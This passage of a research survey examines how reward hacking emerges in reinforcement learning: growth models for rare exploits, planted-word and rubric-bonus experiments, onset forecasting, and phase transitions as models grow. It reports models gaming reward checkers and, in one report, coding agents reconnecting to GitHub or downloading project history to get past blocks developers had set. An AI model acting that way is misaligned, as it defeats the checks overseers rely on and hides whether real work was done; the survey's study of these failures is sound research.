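| Training rule | 0.1% to 1% | 1% to 10% | 10% to 50% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | 905 | 95 | 13 | 1,013 |
| Normalized, groups of 16 | 236 | 27 | 6 | 269 |
| Normalized, groups of 64 | 120 | 17 | 5 | 142 |
| Normalized, very large groups | 43 | 14 | 5 | 63 |

Only the ratios carry over to real training, where η is different. With larger groups, the exploit reaches the halfway mark in fewer steps but after more attempts. Groups of 64 take about 9,100 attempts, compared with about 4,300 for groups of 16.

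Luck also affects the timing, mostly at the start. With groups of 16, the first hit takes 63 steps on average. That hit multiplies the odds of the exploit by 1.27, so the next takes about 50 more steps, and the waits keep shrinking. Because a few long early waits make up most of the total, the step at which identical runs reach the halfway mark would have a standard deviation of about 100.

### Why the rise looks sudden

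In the plain case and in each normalized case with a realistic group size, the policy produces the exploit in less than 1 percent of rollouts for over 80 percent of the time. A developer who reads 100 rollouts at each checkpoint would usually see no exploit during that period, and would then see it go from one rollout in ten to half of them in a few steps. But the policy could produce the exploit from the first step, and training made it more frequent by raising the exploit's logit throughout.

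Real training may add some new ability during the flat stretch. Beigi and colleagues' model could identify cheating mechanisms about 60 steps before it cheated steadily. They describe this knowledge as a learned capability that builds up during training on a faulty reward, before any hacking is visible. A sudden rise in cheating can therefore happen without any change in ability, but it doesn't prove that ability stayed the same.

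### Competition from honest behaviour

Most training tasks also have honest solutions. Suppose each behaviour has its own logit, and an exploit with probability p and an honest solution with probability h both earn full reward. Under the plain gradient, log(p/h) then changes at a rate proportional to p − h. The more common behaviour therefore becomes more common relative to the other, so a rare exploit becomes even rarer relative to a common honest solution. Once nearly every attempt passes, neither behaviour is reinforced further.

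Under pass/fail scoring, a rare exploit starts to become more common on tasks where honest success is even rarer. It can then spread to other tasks because the network uses the same weights for all of them.

A mediocre behaviour can also slow the growth of an exploit. Suppose most attempts earn half marks, some earn nothing and a very few exploit the scorer for full marks. Half marks is then slightly above average, and because the mediocre behaviour is so common, its logit rises faster than the exploit's. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, call this self-trapping and show that it can make the escape from a poor policy exponentially slow. In a simulation in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020), a badly chosen starting policy stayed near an inferior choice for about 8 million iterations. Developers can't rely on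 this effect, because it depends on the starting policy and the other rewards available, but it means the two-behaviour model gives something close to the fastest case.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) treats GRPO as a repeated calculation in which the success probability after each round depends on the previous round's probability and on that of a fixed reference policy. If the probability converges, it converges to a value that the calculation leaves unchanged. When training keeps the policy close to a reference policy in this way, an exploit may stop becoming more frequent before it appears in every rollout.

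### A test with planted words

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) is nearly a direct test of the growth model. Prime Intellect, a company that sells AI training infrastructure, asked a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to write a story about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded stories that contained a chosen word. The prompt had no other requirements, so little competed with the hidden reward. The company tested several words, each in a separate training run of 100 steps.

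The last two columns below show values calculated from the equations for very large groups and for the plain gradient, both scaled to match the result for "copper".

| Word | Share of stories before training | Steps to reach half | Square-root rule | 1/p rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 | 64 | 89 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 37 | 30 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 20 | 10 |
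| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 8 | 2 |

The square-root rule works well for the more common words. "Tuesday" took longer than the rule predicts, as would be expected if there was fewer than one hit per group on average. The word appeared in 47.7 percent of stories at step 100, and that share was still rising.

Prime Intellect concludes that no exploit is too rare to become common and that rarity only delays it. The data support this less firmly than the wording suggests. All the starting shares are whole multiples of 1/640, so the figure for "Tuesday" probably comes from a single occurrence in 640 stories, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.004 to 0.9 percent. Inserting one word is also about as easy as an exploit can be, and even the rarest example was far more common than one in a million.

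As expected, the exploit spread more slowly when it competed with an intended task that the model could still learn. In a second set of runs, the prompts imposed explicit writing rules, and the hidden reward was for the word "silver". When the visible score required the model to pass every check at once, the score stayed near zero, and "silver" reached half of the answers at step 38. When the only check was one that the model already passed, "silver" reached that level at step 47. The slowest take-off, at step 77, came when the visible score averaged seven checks, which let the model improve gradually.

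Another rule banned the letter "v", which "silver" contains. This ban helped the exploit because so many other words contain "v" that the visible score soon stopped improving. An instruction not to write about metals also made the exploit take off earlier, at step 41 instead of step 64, perhaps because it exposed the model to related words. Prime Intellect reports one figure per setting, so small differences could be chance.

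The "silver" runs followed the curve that the equations predict. The word's frequency stayed close to zero, rose to about half of the answers over roughly 20 steps, and then came to dominate. The variance of the hidden reward peaked within two steps of take-off, as expected, because a yes/no reward given with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is greatest when p is one half.

### Exploits that accompany good work

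How quickly an exploit becomes usual behaviour depends on more than its starting frequency. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on open-ended tasks, with a larger language model grading its answers against a list of criteria. They added a bonus of 0.5 to the grade whenever an answer contained a particular feature, such as self-praise. They recorded the grade with and without the bonus, so they could see when the two diverged.

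The researchers tested four features on each of two data sets, one for following instructions and one for health questions. Hacking emerged in six of the eight settings. They defined its start as the point when the gap between the two grades became clear and the feature was common among high-scoring answers. This is a different measure from the point when the feature appears in half of the rollouts.

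The researchers also calculated an odds ratio for the first 60 steps of each run to measure how strongly the feature was associated with good answers. A ratio above 1 means that good answers were more likely than bad ones to show the feature.

| Task and rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|
| Health questions, blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health questions, certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
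| Instructions, certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions, particular format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Health questions, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Within each data set, without exception, the less a feature accompanied good work, the later hacking began. An exploit that occurs in good answers gets reinforced along with them, before it has produced much reward on its own. Six runs are too few to separate this effect from differences in how common each feature was at the start, and Wang and colleagues suggest that rarity explains the two settings where hacking never appeared.

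Some exploits spread more slowly than others. In five of the runs, use of the feature grew by at least 40 percent within 100 steps of the start of hacking. The exception was the required format, which took about 140 steps to go from 20 to 30 percent of answers, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1. When asked directly for that format, the model produced it only 66 percent of the time, compared with at least 95 percent for the other features. When a policy performs an exploit unreliably, it has to learn the skill while the exploit spreads, so the exploit spreads only as fast as the policy learns it.

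### Predicting onset

Before starting a training run, Deng and colleagues tried to forecast onset, the first step at which at least half of the rollouts contain an exploit. Their 325 GRPO runs used Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters and a pool of medium and hard programming problems.

Each run had one of two deliberate loopholes. In 305 runs, the prompt named run_tests() as the function that would evaluate the program but did not show it, so a model could get full reward by writing its own version that passed. In the other 20 runs, the prompt included example tests and passing those was enough, so a model could store the expected answers instead of solving the problem. The reward was 0.5 for code that compiled, plus 3 for passing either the real tests or the loophole check.

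Exploits that were rare at first could still become common. In the runs with visible examples, wrong programs that happened to pass the examples were initially fairly common and plainly stored answers were much rarer, but stored answers eventually dominated.

The forecasting tool, SimHack, tracks the probabilities of a correct program, a hack and anything else for each problem, without modelling the network. At every simulated step, it draws a batch of outcomes from these probabilities, then adjusts the probabilities for all problems according to which outcomes earned above-average reward. It uses a few real runs to estimate the size of these adjustments, including how far a hack on one problem raises hacking on others. SimHack is an elaborate version of the two-behaviour model, with competition and spread between tasks fitted to data.

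In the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of the smaller model and predicted onset in the larger one under eight training recipes not used in the fitting. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3 percent on average. For comparison, they used five real runs of each recipe to predict the median of another five, which gave an average error of 23.5 percent. The simulation can beat real runs because five runs with scattered onsets give a noisy median, whereas SimHack takes its median from 100 simulated runs.

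The recipe with the lowest learning rate lowers both average errors. Runs that never reached onset were counted as reaching it at the final step, and both methods had an error of exactly zero for this recipe, presumably because hardly any of its runs reached onset. Without it, the average errors are 12.9 and 26.9 percent. SimHack still does better in six of the remaining seven recipes, and it ranked all eight by onset with a correlation of 0.85, against 0.67 for the real runs.

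The initial hacking rate did not determine the onset of hacking by itself. When Deng and colleagues changed the learning rate, the order of the problems or the number of rollouts, the same policy reached a hacking rate of one half at quite different steps. This is consistent with the growth equations, in which the starting frequency is only one of several terms. Raising the number of rollouts per problem from 16 to 32 or 64 brought the onset forward, as the equations predict. But each step then uses two or four times as many rollouts, so the result doesn't show that larger groups find exploits with less computing power.

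Putting easy problems first also led to earlier onset of hacking than many other orders did. Deng and colleagues think this may be because the hard problems are then grouped late in training, when few honest solutions compete with the exploit. They used SimHack to choose four orderings intended to delay hacking and tested them in real training. Onset came 96.6 percent later on average than under four ordinary orderings, and the share of correct programs before onset was slightly higher.

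The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours in total, while a single run of the larger model took about 49, so the method saves compute when a developer wants to compare more than a few recipes. It requires example runs on the same pool of problems, with the hacks already labelled. Developers can use it to predict when a known exploit will become the model's usual behaviour, but not whether training will turn up an unknown one.

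### Runs in which little happened

In *Investigating reward hacking*, the non-profit research group EleutherAI reports having trouble getting reinforcement learning to produce reward hacking. The researchers used about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit, each of which worked on its own faulty checker. Every problem included a hint from which a model could in principle deduce the exploit. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, varying the settings and the mix of exploits. The models learned to hack very slowly or not at all unless the prompt told them to look for exploits.

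In one example run, the gap between the faulty checker's score and a secure checker's score rose one-fifth as fast as the reward. Even this gap overstates the hacking, because part of the gap came from genuine attempts with bugs that the faulty checker missed.

Deng and colleagues saw hacking become dominant in smaller models of the same family, so model size can't explain the difference. The number of exploits probably explains it. When one loophole works on every problem, finding it on one problem makes the model more likely to use it on the others. With 26 exploits, finding one that works on one kind of checker helps with the others only if the model learns something more general, such as a habit of looking for weaknesses.

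A further experiment suggests that Qwen3 models don't readily learn to use exploits unprompted. EleutherAI trained several models directly on 371 worked examples of 13 exploits and tested them on 13 others. When told to look for exploits, Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35 percent of the new ones. Without that instruction, the OpenAI model still exploited about 25 percent of cases, but the Qwen model exploited fewer than 5 percent. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen exploits that appear in unprompted rollouts, so it has little to strengthen in a model that finds exploits on request but seldom uses them otherwise.

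### Looking for an early warning

If exploits become more likely for most of a run without being seen, a way to measure very small probabilities would be valuable. In a follow-up, EleutherAI tried importance sampling, which makes a rare event more common and then corrects for the change. The researchers had another language model write the first words of a piece of reasoning, chosen to make an exploit likely, and the model under study continued from there. They then weighted each resulting exploit by how likely the model under study was to write that opening itself, relative to the other model. If an opening leads to an exploit one time in ten, and the model under study is 100,000 times less likely to write it than the other model, the estimated probability of the exploit is one in a million.

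The researchers trained a copy of the model on exploits without any reasoning, then let the copy reason and used its first words as natural-sounding openings. They applied the method to GPT-OSS 20B during supervised training on worked examples of exploits. Because this was not reinforcement learning, the experiment tests the measurement more than the growth of exploits under a reward.

The estimates were poor at the early checkpoints, when they mattered most. At the first checkpoint, the method estimated an exploit rate of 3 in a billion, while direct sampling of about 10,000 attempts gave 2.9 in 10,000. The estimates were two to five orders of magnitude too low over the first three checkpoints evaluated, and came close to the true rate only after exploits were common enough to count.

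The failure arose because the openings mentioned cheating, whereas most early exploits came from reasoning that did not. Of 56 exploits produced at step 15, 62.5 percent came from reasoning that contained no word such as "exploit", "cheat" or "bypass". By step 44, this was true of only 16.7 percent of 192 exploits. The early exploits looked accidental, as if ordinary reasoning had happened to end in code that fooled the checker. In reinforcement learning, the scorer would reward these accidents as much as deliberate hacks, so an exploit's slow phase may pass without any sign in the model's reasoning.

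The trend in the estimates predicted later exploits better than their level did. From the first few checkpoints, the trend perfectly separated 6 cases in which a type of exploit later passed a rate of 10 percent from 10 cases in which it did not. But 8 of those 10 came from models that had never trained on exploits, and distinguishing such a model from one that had is much easier than predicting how a single run will develop. Nobody has yet shown that the trend predicts exploits in reinforcement learning.

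### New exploits after the old ones are closed

The growth model covers one exploit, but a training environment can contain many. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes what happened when developers at Alibaba closed the known exploits and kept training. Their 80-billion-parameter model learned to fix bugs in real software projects from the code-hosting site GitHub. Each project's later history already contained the true fix, so the obvious exploit was to look it up. The developers removed the links to the online copy and the branches and tags that could lead to later versions.

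Many new exploits appeared in the later stages of training. The agents reconnected the project to GitHub, downloaded a fresh copy or fetched the history with general-purpose download tools. The developers blocked any command that combined a link to a code repository with a word for network access, and told the agent why. They left the network on because the tasks required installing software and reading documentation. When they read transcripts afterwards, they found that the hacking had effectively stopped. With the blocker in place, performance continued to improve, and the average length of an attempt grew from 50 to 130 turns.

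The Qwen Team attributes the new exploits to the model's growing capability. That may be right, but later stages also come after many more rollouts, and even an agent of fixed ability would eventually try a download command by chance and be rewarded for it. Longer attempts also give an agent more chances to find one. The training curve can't separate these explanations, and the report doesn't count how often each exploit occurred.

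More than one laboratory has seen this behaviour. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models in training also retrieved repairs from a project's history, and that others copied the answer from leftover build files or a parallel source folder. Its developers removed each of these sources. Closing a loophole sets one exploit's probability to zero, but the others can still become more frequent. Because they start at lower frequencies, they tend to surface later in the run.

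### Supplying the exploit in advance

The easiest way to shorten the slow phase is to tell the model about the exploit, because the length of that phase depends heavily on the exploit's starting frequency. Where the 1/p rule holds, raising the frequency from one in 100,000 to one in 100 shortens the wait by a factor of 1,000, which is more than any practical increase in rollouts would achieve.

Researchers who want to study hacking already rely on this. Lyu and colleagues planted their junk answers for this reason, and EleutherAI's Qwen models needed an explicit prompt. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses a more realistic method, modelled on MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025). The researchers gave models with 7 to 14 billion parameters the relevant knowledge before 500 steps of GRPO on programming problems. In one version, the prompt described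 how the exploits worked. In another, the model first trained on synthetic documents about the system that would run and test its programs.

The documents stand in for what a model might read during ordinary training on large collections of text. Such a document only has to raise the chance that some early rollout tries the exploit, even if it doesn't make the model more inclined to cheat, because the reward can then reinforce the exploit until it becomes common. If the training text described an exploit, a developer who uses only the exploit's complexity to estimate how long it will take to appear could be wrong by orders of magnitude.

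## Sudden changes in behaviour as models grow

An exploit can quickly come to dominate a network's behaviour within one training run, while the network stays the same size. Developers also need to know what happens when they train a larger network on the same flawed reward. If hacking increases steadily with size, they can measure it in small networks and extrapolate, but if it appears suddenly above some size, they will get little warning from small networks.

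Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) did the first systematic study of this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained agents of many sizes in four simulated environments and found that the larger ones often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In some cases, the agent's behaviour changed qualitatively at a certain size and the true reward fell sharply. They call this a phase transition, a term from physics for changes such as water freezing.

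### Four environments and nine flawed rewards

In the traffic environment, the agent controls the acceleration of one or more self-driving cars among simulated human drivers. In the COVID environment, it sets social-distancing rules for a population modelled on Austin, Texas. Each day it moves the rules up or down a five-stage scale or leaves them unchanged. It sees test results but not the true number of infections. In the Atari game Riverraid, the agent flies a plane over a river. In the glucose environment, it decides every five minutes how much insulin to give a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes.

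Pan and colleagues wrote nine proxy rewards for these environments, with three types of flaw. A misweighted proxy measures the right things but gives one of them too much or too little weight. A proxy with an ontological error measures a different quantity that seems to express the same idea, such as average speed instead of average journey time. A proxy with an error of scope measures only part of the system, such as the roads near a junction, so an agent can improve its score by pushing congestion elsewhere.

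The table shows what happened to the true reward as the networks grew.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Type | True reward fell | Phase transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces journey time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
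| Traffic | Speed counts only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Too small a penalty for health costs | Misweighting | No | No |
| COVID | Political cost left out | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | Ontological | No | No |
| Glucose | Health risk replaces financial cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

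True reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those the fall was a phase transition.

Pan and colleagues think of an agent's optimisation power as the range of policies it can effectively search. They increased it mainly by making the networks wider and deeper, which changed the number of parameters by two to four orders of magnitude, depending on the environment. They also varied three other things, each in one environment, to check that the effect was not specific to network size.

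In Riverraid, training for more steps first raised the true reward and then lowered it. The proxy in this test gave too little weight to smooth movement. Increasing network size had not lowered the true reward under the same flaw, so a "no" in the table means only that larger networks did not reduce the true reward over the range of sizes tested.

In the traffic environment, Pan and colleagues rounded the agent's acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. When they made the step smaller, giving the agent finer control, the proxy reward stayed about the same while the true reward fell. In the COVID environment, more random testing gave the agent better information, and again the proxy reward hardly changed while the true reward fell slightly. These two results are harder to interpret as effects of stronger search, because the agents' proxy reward did not improve. Perhaps many policies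 earn nearly the same proxy reward, and the extra precision only changed which of them training reached.

### The car that stops on the ramp

The clearest phase transition occurred where cars join a highway from a ramp. The designers want to minimise the average journey time, but the proxy rewards high average speed. Small policies merge, which slightly slows the cars already on the highway. Larger policies stop the car on the ramp and never merge. Because the highway cars greatly outnumber the ramp cars, this raises the average speed, but it also makes the average journey longer.

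An example with invented numbers shows how a stopped car can raise the average speed while making the average journey longer. Suppose nine cars are on the highway, one is on the ramp, and each has a kilometre to travel. If the ramp car merges, all ten drive at 20 metres per second and take 50 seconds. If it stops, the other nine drive at 23 metres per second, and the average speed of the ten rises to 20.7. Those nine take about 43 seconds each, but the stopped car is still on the ramp when the simulation ends after 300 seconds, so the average journey time rises to at least 69 seconds. In this example, stopping raises the average speed only if the highway cars speed up by more than a ninth.

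The small policies probably merged because training led them to a different strategy, or because they could not stop the car in a way that helped the traffic enough. It seems unlikely that they were unable to represent the exploit, since even a tiny network could presumably learn to brake all the time.

This was also an unusually bad proxy. Pan and colleagues calculated the correlation between the proxy and true rewards over 30 rollouts, and found it was negative only in this case. Reward hacking also occurred with positively correlated rewards, but not when the correlation was very high. The correlation was lower in trained policies than in policies from the first 1 percent of training, so a check on early behaviour would overstate how well the proxy tracks the true reward later.

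### Earlier lockdowns, costlier insulin and a stationary plane

In the COVID case, the proxy covers public health and the economy but leaves out political cost. Larger models tighten the rules sooner than smaller ones. This keeps both hospital use and the average severity of the rules low, but it imposes restrictions when the public sees little sign of illness. Pan and colleagues count the resulting unrest as a loss of true reward. A government that cared only about health and the economy would prefer the larger model's behaviour, so whether that behaviour counts as an exploit depends heavily on what the true reward includes.

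The glucose result also depends on a value judgement. The proxy rewards a low risk of dangerously low blood sugar, whereas the true reward is based on the expected cost to a patient who can't afford the safest treatment. Larger policies reduced the risk further but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced a hospital visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so a visit costs about as much as 4,200 units. At these prices, the larger policy's treatment was more expensive overall. Its true reward fell without a phase transition, probably because an agent can increase a dose gradually but can't partly merge a car into traffic.

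In Riverraid, Pan and colleagues used a proxy reward for a "pacifist run", in which the plane survives as long as possible while shooting as little as it can. The true reward was the ordinary game score, which the agent can raise by shooting enemies. Larger agents flew more skilfully and shot less, but they survived longer and collected points at checkpoints, so the true reward rose along with the proxy.

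Some agents nevertheless found a bug that held the plane still at the start of a level while the simulator kept running. They survived without shooting and earned a high proxy reward. Individual runs could contain an exploit even though the two rewards matched well across network sizes. Finding this bug may have depended more on what an agent happened to try than on its size.

### How smooth improvement can produce a threshold

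A system's behaviour can change suddenly even when its ability grows gradually. Suppose that an honest strategy always earns 10 points of both proxy and true reward, while an exploit earns 2 points of true reward and 2c points of proxy reward, where c is the system's capability. A system that chooses the strategy with the higher proxy reward will be honest while c is below 5 and switch to the exploit once c exceeds 5, which cuts its true reward from 10 to 2.

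| Capability c | Exploit's proxy reward | Best strategy | Proxy reward earned | True reward earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | Honest | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 8 | Honest | 10 | 10 |
| 4.9 | 9.8 | Honest | 10 | 10 |
| 5.1 | 10.2 | Exploit | 10.2 | 2 |
| 6 | 12 | Exploit | 12 | 2 |
| 8 | 16 | Exploit | 16 | 2 |

The system's skill at the exploit improves steadily. At c = 5, the exploit overtakes the honest strategy and the true reward drops from 10 to 2. Someone who watches only the true reward sees it stay flat and then suddenly drop. A developer who already knows the exploit and measures its proxy reward separately can easily forecast the change, because that reward rises from 6 to 8 to 9.8 beforehand.

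The proxy reward earned, max(10, 2c), stays at 10 until c = 5 and then rises steadily, without a jump. But Pan and colleagues report that at their transitions the proxy reward rose rapidly while the true reward dropped. The simple model can't produce that combination, but late discovery of the exploit can. If training fails to find the exploit until c = 8, the proxy reward jumps from 10 to 16 just as the true reward falls. A sudden rise in proxy reward may therefore mean that smaller networks missed an exploit that would already have earned them more proxy reward.

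Real policies don't always choose the strategy with the highest proxy reward, which blurs the threshold. Suppose that each extra point of proxy reward multiplies the odds of choosing a strategy by e, about 2.7. The system then uses the exploit 12 percent of the time at c = 4, half the time at c = 5 and 88 percent of the time at c = 6. Its average true reward falls from 9 to 6 to 3. Averaging over tasks blurs the change much more. If different tasks have thresholds spread evenly from c = 3 to c = 13, the average true reward falls by 0.8 points for each unit of capability, with no visible jump. A traffic simulation with one merge has few thresholds, but a language model's training set may have thousands.

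A switch can also happen when the developer changes the reward. In the example, a patch that cuts the exploit's reward by 3 points moves the threshold to c = 6.5, so the exploit disappears at c = 6 and returns as the system improves. If another exploit now earns more than 10, the system switches straight to that one instead. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) develops a theory of such jumps and argues that patching an incomplete reward can abruptly lead to more sophisticated cheating.

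Strengthening selection from one fixed policy has smoother effects than enlarging the model. Khalaf and colleagues proved that the average true reward then has at most one turning point. Their theorem does not cover a change of network, because a larger network can succeed with strategies that a smaller one performs badly or never produces.

A theorem about sets of policies supports the idea that extra options are dangerous in themselves. Skalse and colleagues proved that almost any proxy can be hacked by a system that may adopt any policy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects their companion result for a system that can choose only from a finite set of policies. Under a technical condition, there is always a proxy that differs meaningfully from the true reward but that such a system cannot hack. Enlarging the set can therefore make a safe proxy unsafe, although the theorem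 gives no size at which this happens.

### How sharp the transitions were

The evidence that the changes were sudden is weaker than the evidence that true reward fell. Pan and colleagues published between 10 and 23 labelled policies for each of five cases. If 13 networks are evenly spaced on a log scale over three orders of magnitude, each has about 1.8 times as many parameters as the one before. A "sudden" change is then one that happens somewhere within a near-doubling of size, and the gaps between sizes are wider if several policies share one size.

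One of the researchers labelled each policy acceptable, problematic or ambiguous by comparing its true reward with that of the others. The published set leaves out the ambiguous policies, so readers can't tell from it how many there were. It includes problematic policies for all four traffic proxies, even though true reward did not fall as models grew for one of them, so bad policies evidently occurred without a clear trend in size.

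Pan and colleagues do not report how many random starts they used at each model size. Two reinforcement learning runs that differ only in their random start can end in different strategies. If the chance of ending in the exploit rises gradually with size, a single run per size will still give a mixture of very good and very bad results, which can by chance look like a sudden jump. Repeated runs at each size would show whether the chance itself jumps.

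Three of the four transitions also came from the traffic simulator, so they are not all independent confirmations. The networks were small by current standards and did not process language. In the merge case, the trusted example of good behaviour came from a network with a single hidden layer of four units. These experiments show that phase transitions can occur, but they are a poor guide to how often to expect them in language models.

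If extrapolation fails, a developer might recognise a bad policy by comparing it with a trusted one. Pan and colleagues tested three detectors that measure how differently two policies act in the same situations. They scored each detector by the chance that it rates a random problematic policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so guessing gives 50 percent. In the merge case, where the reward used average speed instead of journey time, the detectors scored 53, 55 and 71 percent. The best detector for each of the five cases scored between 71 and 89 percent, but every detector scored below 60 percent on at least one case, and a developer would not know beforehand which detector suits the next exploit.

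### Whether the measurement creates the jump

Researchers have had a similar dispute about useful abilities. Some language models seem unable to do a task until they reach a certain size, and then do it well. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers.

Suppose an answer has L tokens and a model gets each one right with probability q, independently of the others. The probability of a fully correct answer is q^L, while the average number of wrong tokens is L(1 − q). For five tokens, as q rises from 50 to 70, 90 and 99 percent, the share of fully correct answers rises from 3 to 17, 59 and 95 percent. The average number of wrong tokens falls from 2.5 to 1.5, 0.5 and 0.05. Exact-match scoring hides the early progress because a nearly correct answer gets no credit.

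Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether sudden jumps in ability depend on the choice of metric, using four of OpenAI's GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. In multiplication and addition, accuracy appeared to jump at the largest sizes, but the number of wrong tokens in the same answers fell smoothly. A larger set of test questions showed that even the small models were above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tasks, over 92 percent of the abilities that an earlier annotator had marked as emergent appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics. Schaeffer and colleagues also created artificial jumps in image models by choosing a suitable cut-off.

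Their paper leaves open the possibility of real jumps, and later work disputes how much the explanation covers. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models on two multiple-choice exams using accuracy and two continuous measures, including the probability given to the correct answer. All three measures began to improve only once the model's error at predicting ordinary text had fallen below a certain level. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, cites tasks such as modular arithmetic, where improvement remains discontinuous even after the metric is changed. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures of a model's text. The question was still open when *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) surveyed the field.

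Schaeffer and colleagues give three reasons why a gradual change can look sudden: the metric distorts it, the small models are tested on too little data, and too few large models are tested. These reasons apply to a fall in true reward to different degrees.

A distorted metric cannot explain the fall itself, because any score that ranks better behaviour higher will keep rising as long as behaviour improves. Pan and colleagues' true rewards were also continuous quantities such as journey time, with no pass mark. A continuous metric can still exaggerate how sudden a fall is. Journey time is distance divided by speed, so it rises steeply as a car's speed approaches zero. If larger policies gradually slowed the ramp car, average journey time would stay nearly flat and then rise sharply.

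Too little test data could also hide the exploit. For the labelled traffic policies, Pan and colleagues averaged the true reward over five rollouts. A policy that stops the car at random in 45 percent of rollouts would still show no stops in five rollouts about 5 percent of the time, so small policies might use the exploit occasionally without anyone noticing. The shortage of network sizes is the most serious of the three problems, because neighbouring networks can differ in size by nearly a factor of two and nobody knows how networks between those sizes behave.

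### Later tests with language models

Few known tests published in 2025 and 2026 vary model size while keeping one flawed reward fixed. Three such tests found effects in different directions, and none of them repeats the original simulations with more model sizes and more random starts.

Beigi and colleagues found more hacking in larger models when they trained Qwen2.5 coding models against the same incomplete tests for the same number of steps. The final hacking rate was 8 percent with 1.5 billion parameters, 48 percent with 7 billion and 65 percent with 14 billion. Base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families all ended between 45 and 50 percent, so the rate at that size was not specific to Qwen.

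Beigi and colleagues report three rates that lie almost on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of model size, though they call the pattern threshold-like. The rate rises by about 60 percentage points per tenfold increase in size over the first interval and about 56 over the second. There are no data between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, so the results are compatible with either a threshold or steady growth. The metric objection also applies more directly here than to journey times, because a program counts as a hack only if it earns at least 80 percent of the proxy reward and less than 10 percent of the true reward. Gradual changes in either score can therefore appear as a sudden rise in hacks.

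Models that answer questions about images showed the opposite trend, with larger models hacking less often. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-VL models to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. Their simplest reward depended only on the form of the output and strongly favoured refusal. Under this reward, the share of outputs that a much larger model judged to be hacks fell from 42.6 percent with 2 billion parameters to 33.2 percent with 4 billion, 19.1 percent with 8 billion and 18.3 percent with 32 billion. Even so, the largest model's output after reinforcement learning was worse than its output before in 54.9 percent of comparisons.

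The strategy-switch model can produce such a decline. Models of any size can refuse easily, so the exploit's proxy reward may hardly change as models grow. If honest answers receive more reward as capability rises, the best strategy can switch from the exploit to honest work. This fits Yao and colleagues' results with a second reward, which also looked for keywords from a correct answer. Under that reward, hacking fell from 25.5 percent in the smallest model to 11.9 percent in the largest. The strategy switch doesn't explain the decline under the simplest reward, which ignored whether an answer was correct.

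The effect of model size also depended on the learning algorithm, so a trend found with one algorithm may not hold with another. In a stress test, Yao and colleagues gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and took away 1 point for anything else. With GRPO, the hacking rate stayed between 48 and 53 percent across model sizes. With RLOO, which compares each attempt with the average of the others in its group, it stayed at 67 to 68 percent. However, the share of harmless questions that received worse answers than before rose under RLOO from 79.5 percent at 2 billion parameters to 86.1 percent at 8 billion. With DAPO, which limits each update differently, the hacking rate fell from 67.2 to 45.5 percent over the same range of sizes.

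In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found that model size had almost no effect on one measure of reward hacking. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini checking each answer against a list of criteria. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria for which the model had newly gained credit and asked three stronger models whether it had earned that credit. For all three model sizes, the share that all three judges rejected began near 39 percent and rose by about 25 percentage points during training. Because this is a share of newly gained credit, the models could still have differed in their total amount of hacking.

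*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) always used a reward model the same size as the policy. A larger policy therefore also faced a different proxy, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of policy size. Gao and colleagues kept the proxy fixed but tested only two policy sizes, too few to reveal a threshold.

Another way to test the switch is to keep the model fixed and vary how much reward it gets for honest work. Lyu and colleagues sampled their small policy eight times on each of 21,845 mathematics problems and used the results to form equal-sized pools of easy and hard problems. The policy adopted the planted exploits only on hard problems, where the advantage for an accepted exploit was about 2.6 times as large as on easy ones. More of the same problems would be easy for a larger model, which should reduce hacking unless the model also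 became better at the exploit.

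## What longer and wider search turns up

Guided search starts each step from one of the best candidates found so far, which requires no change to the network or the reward.

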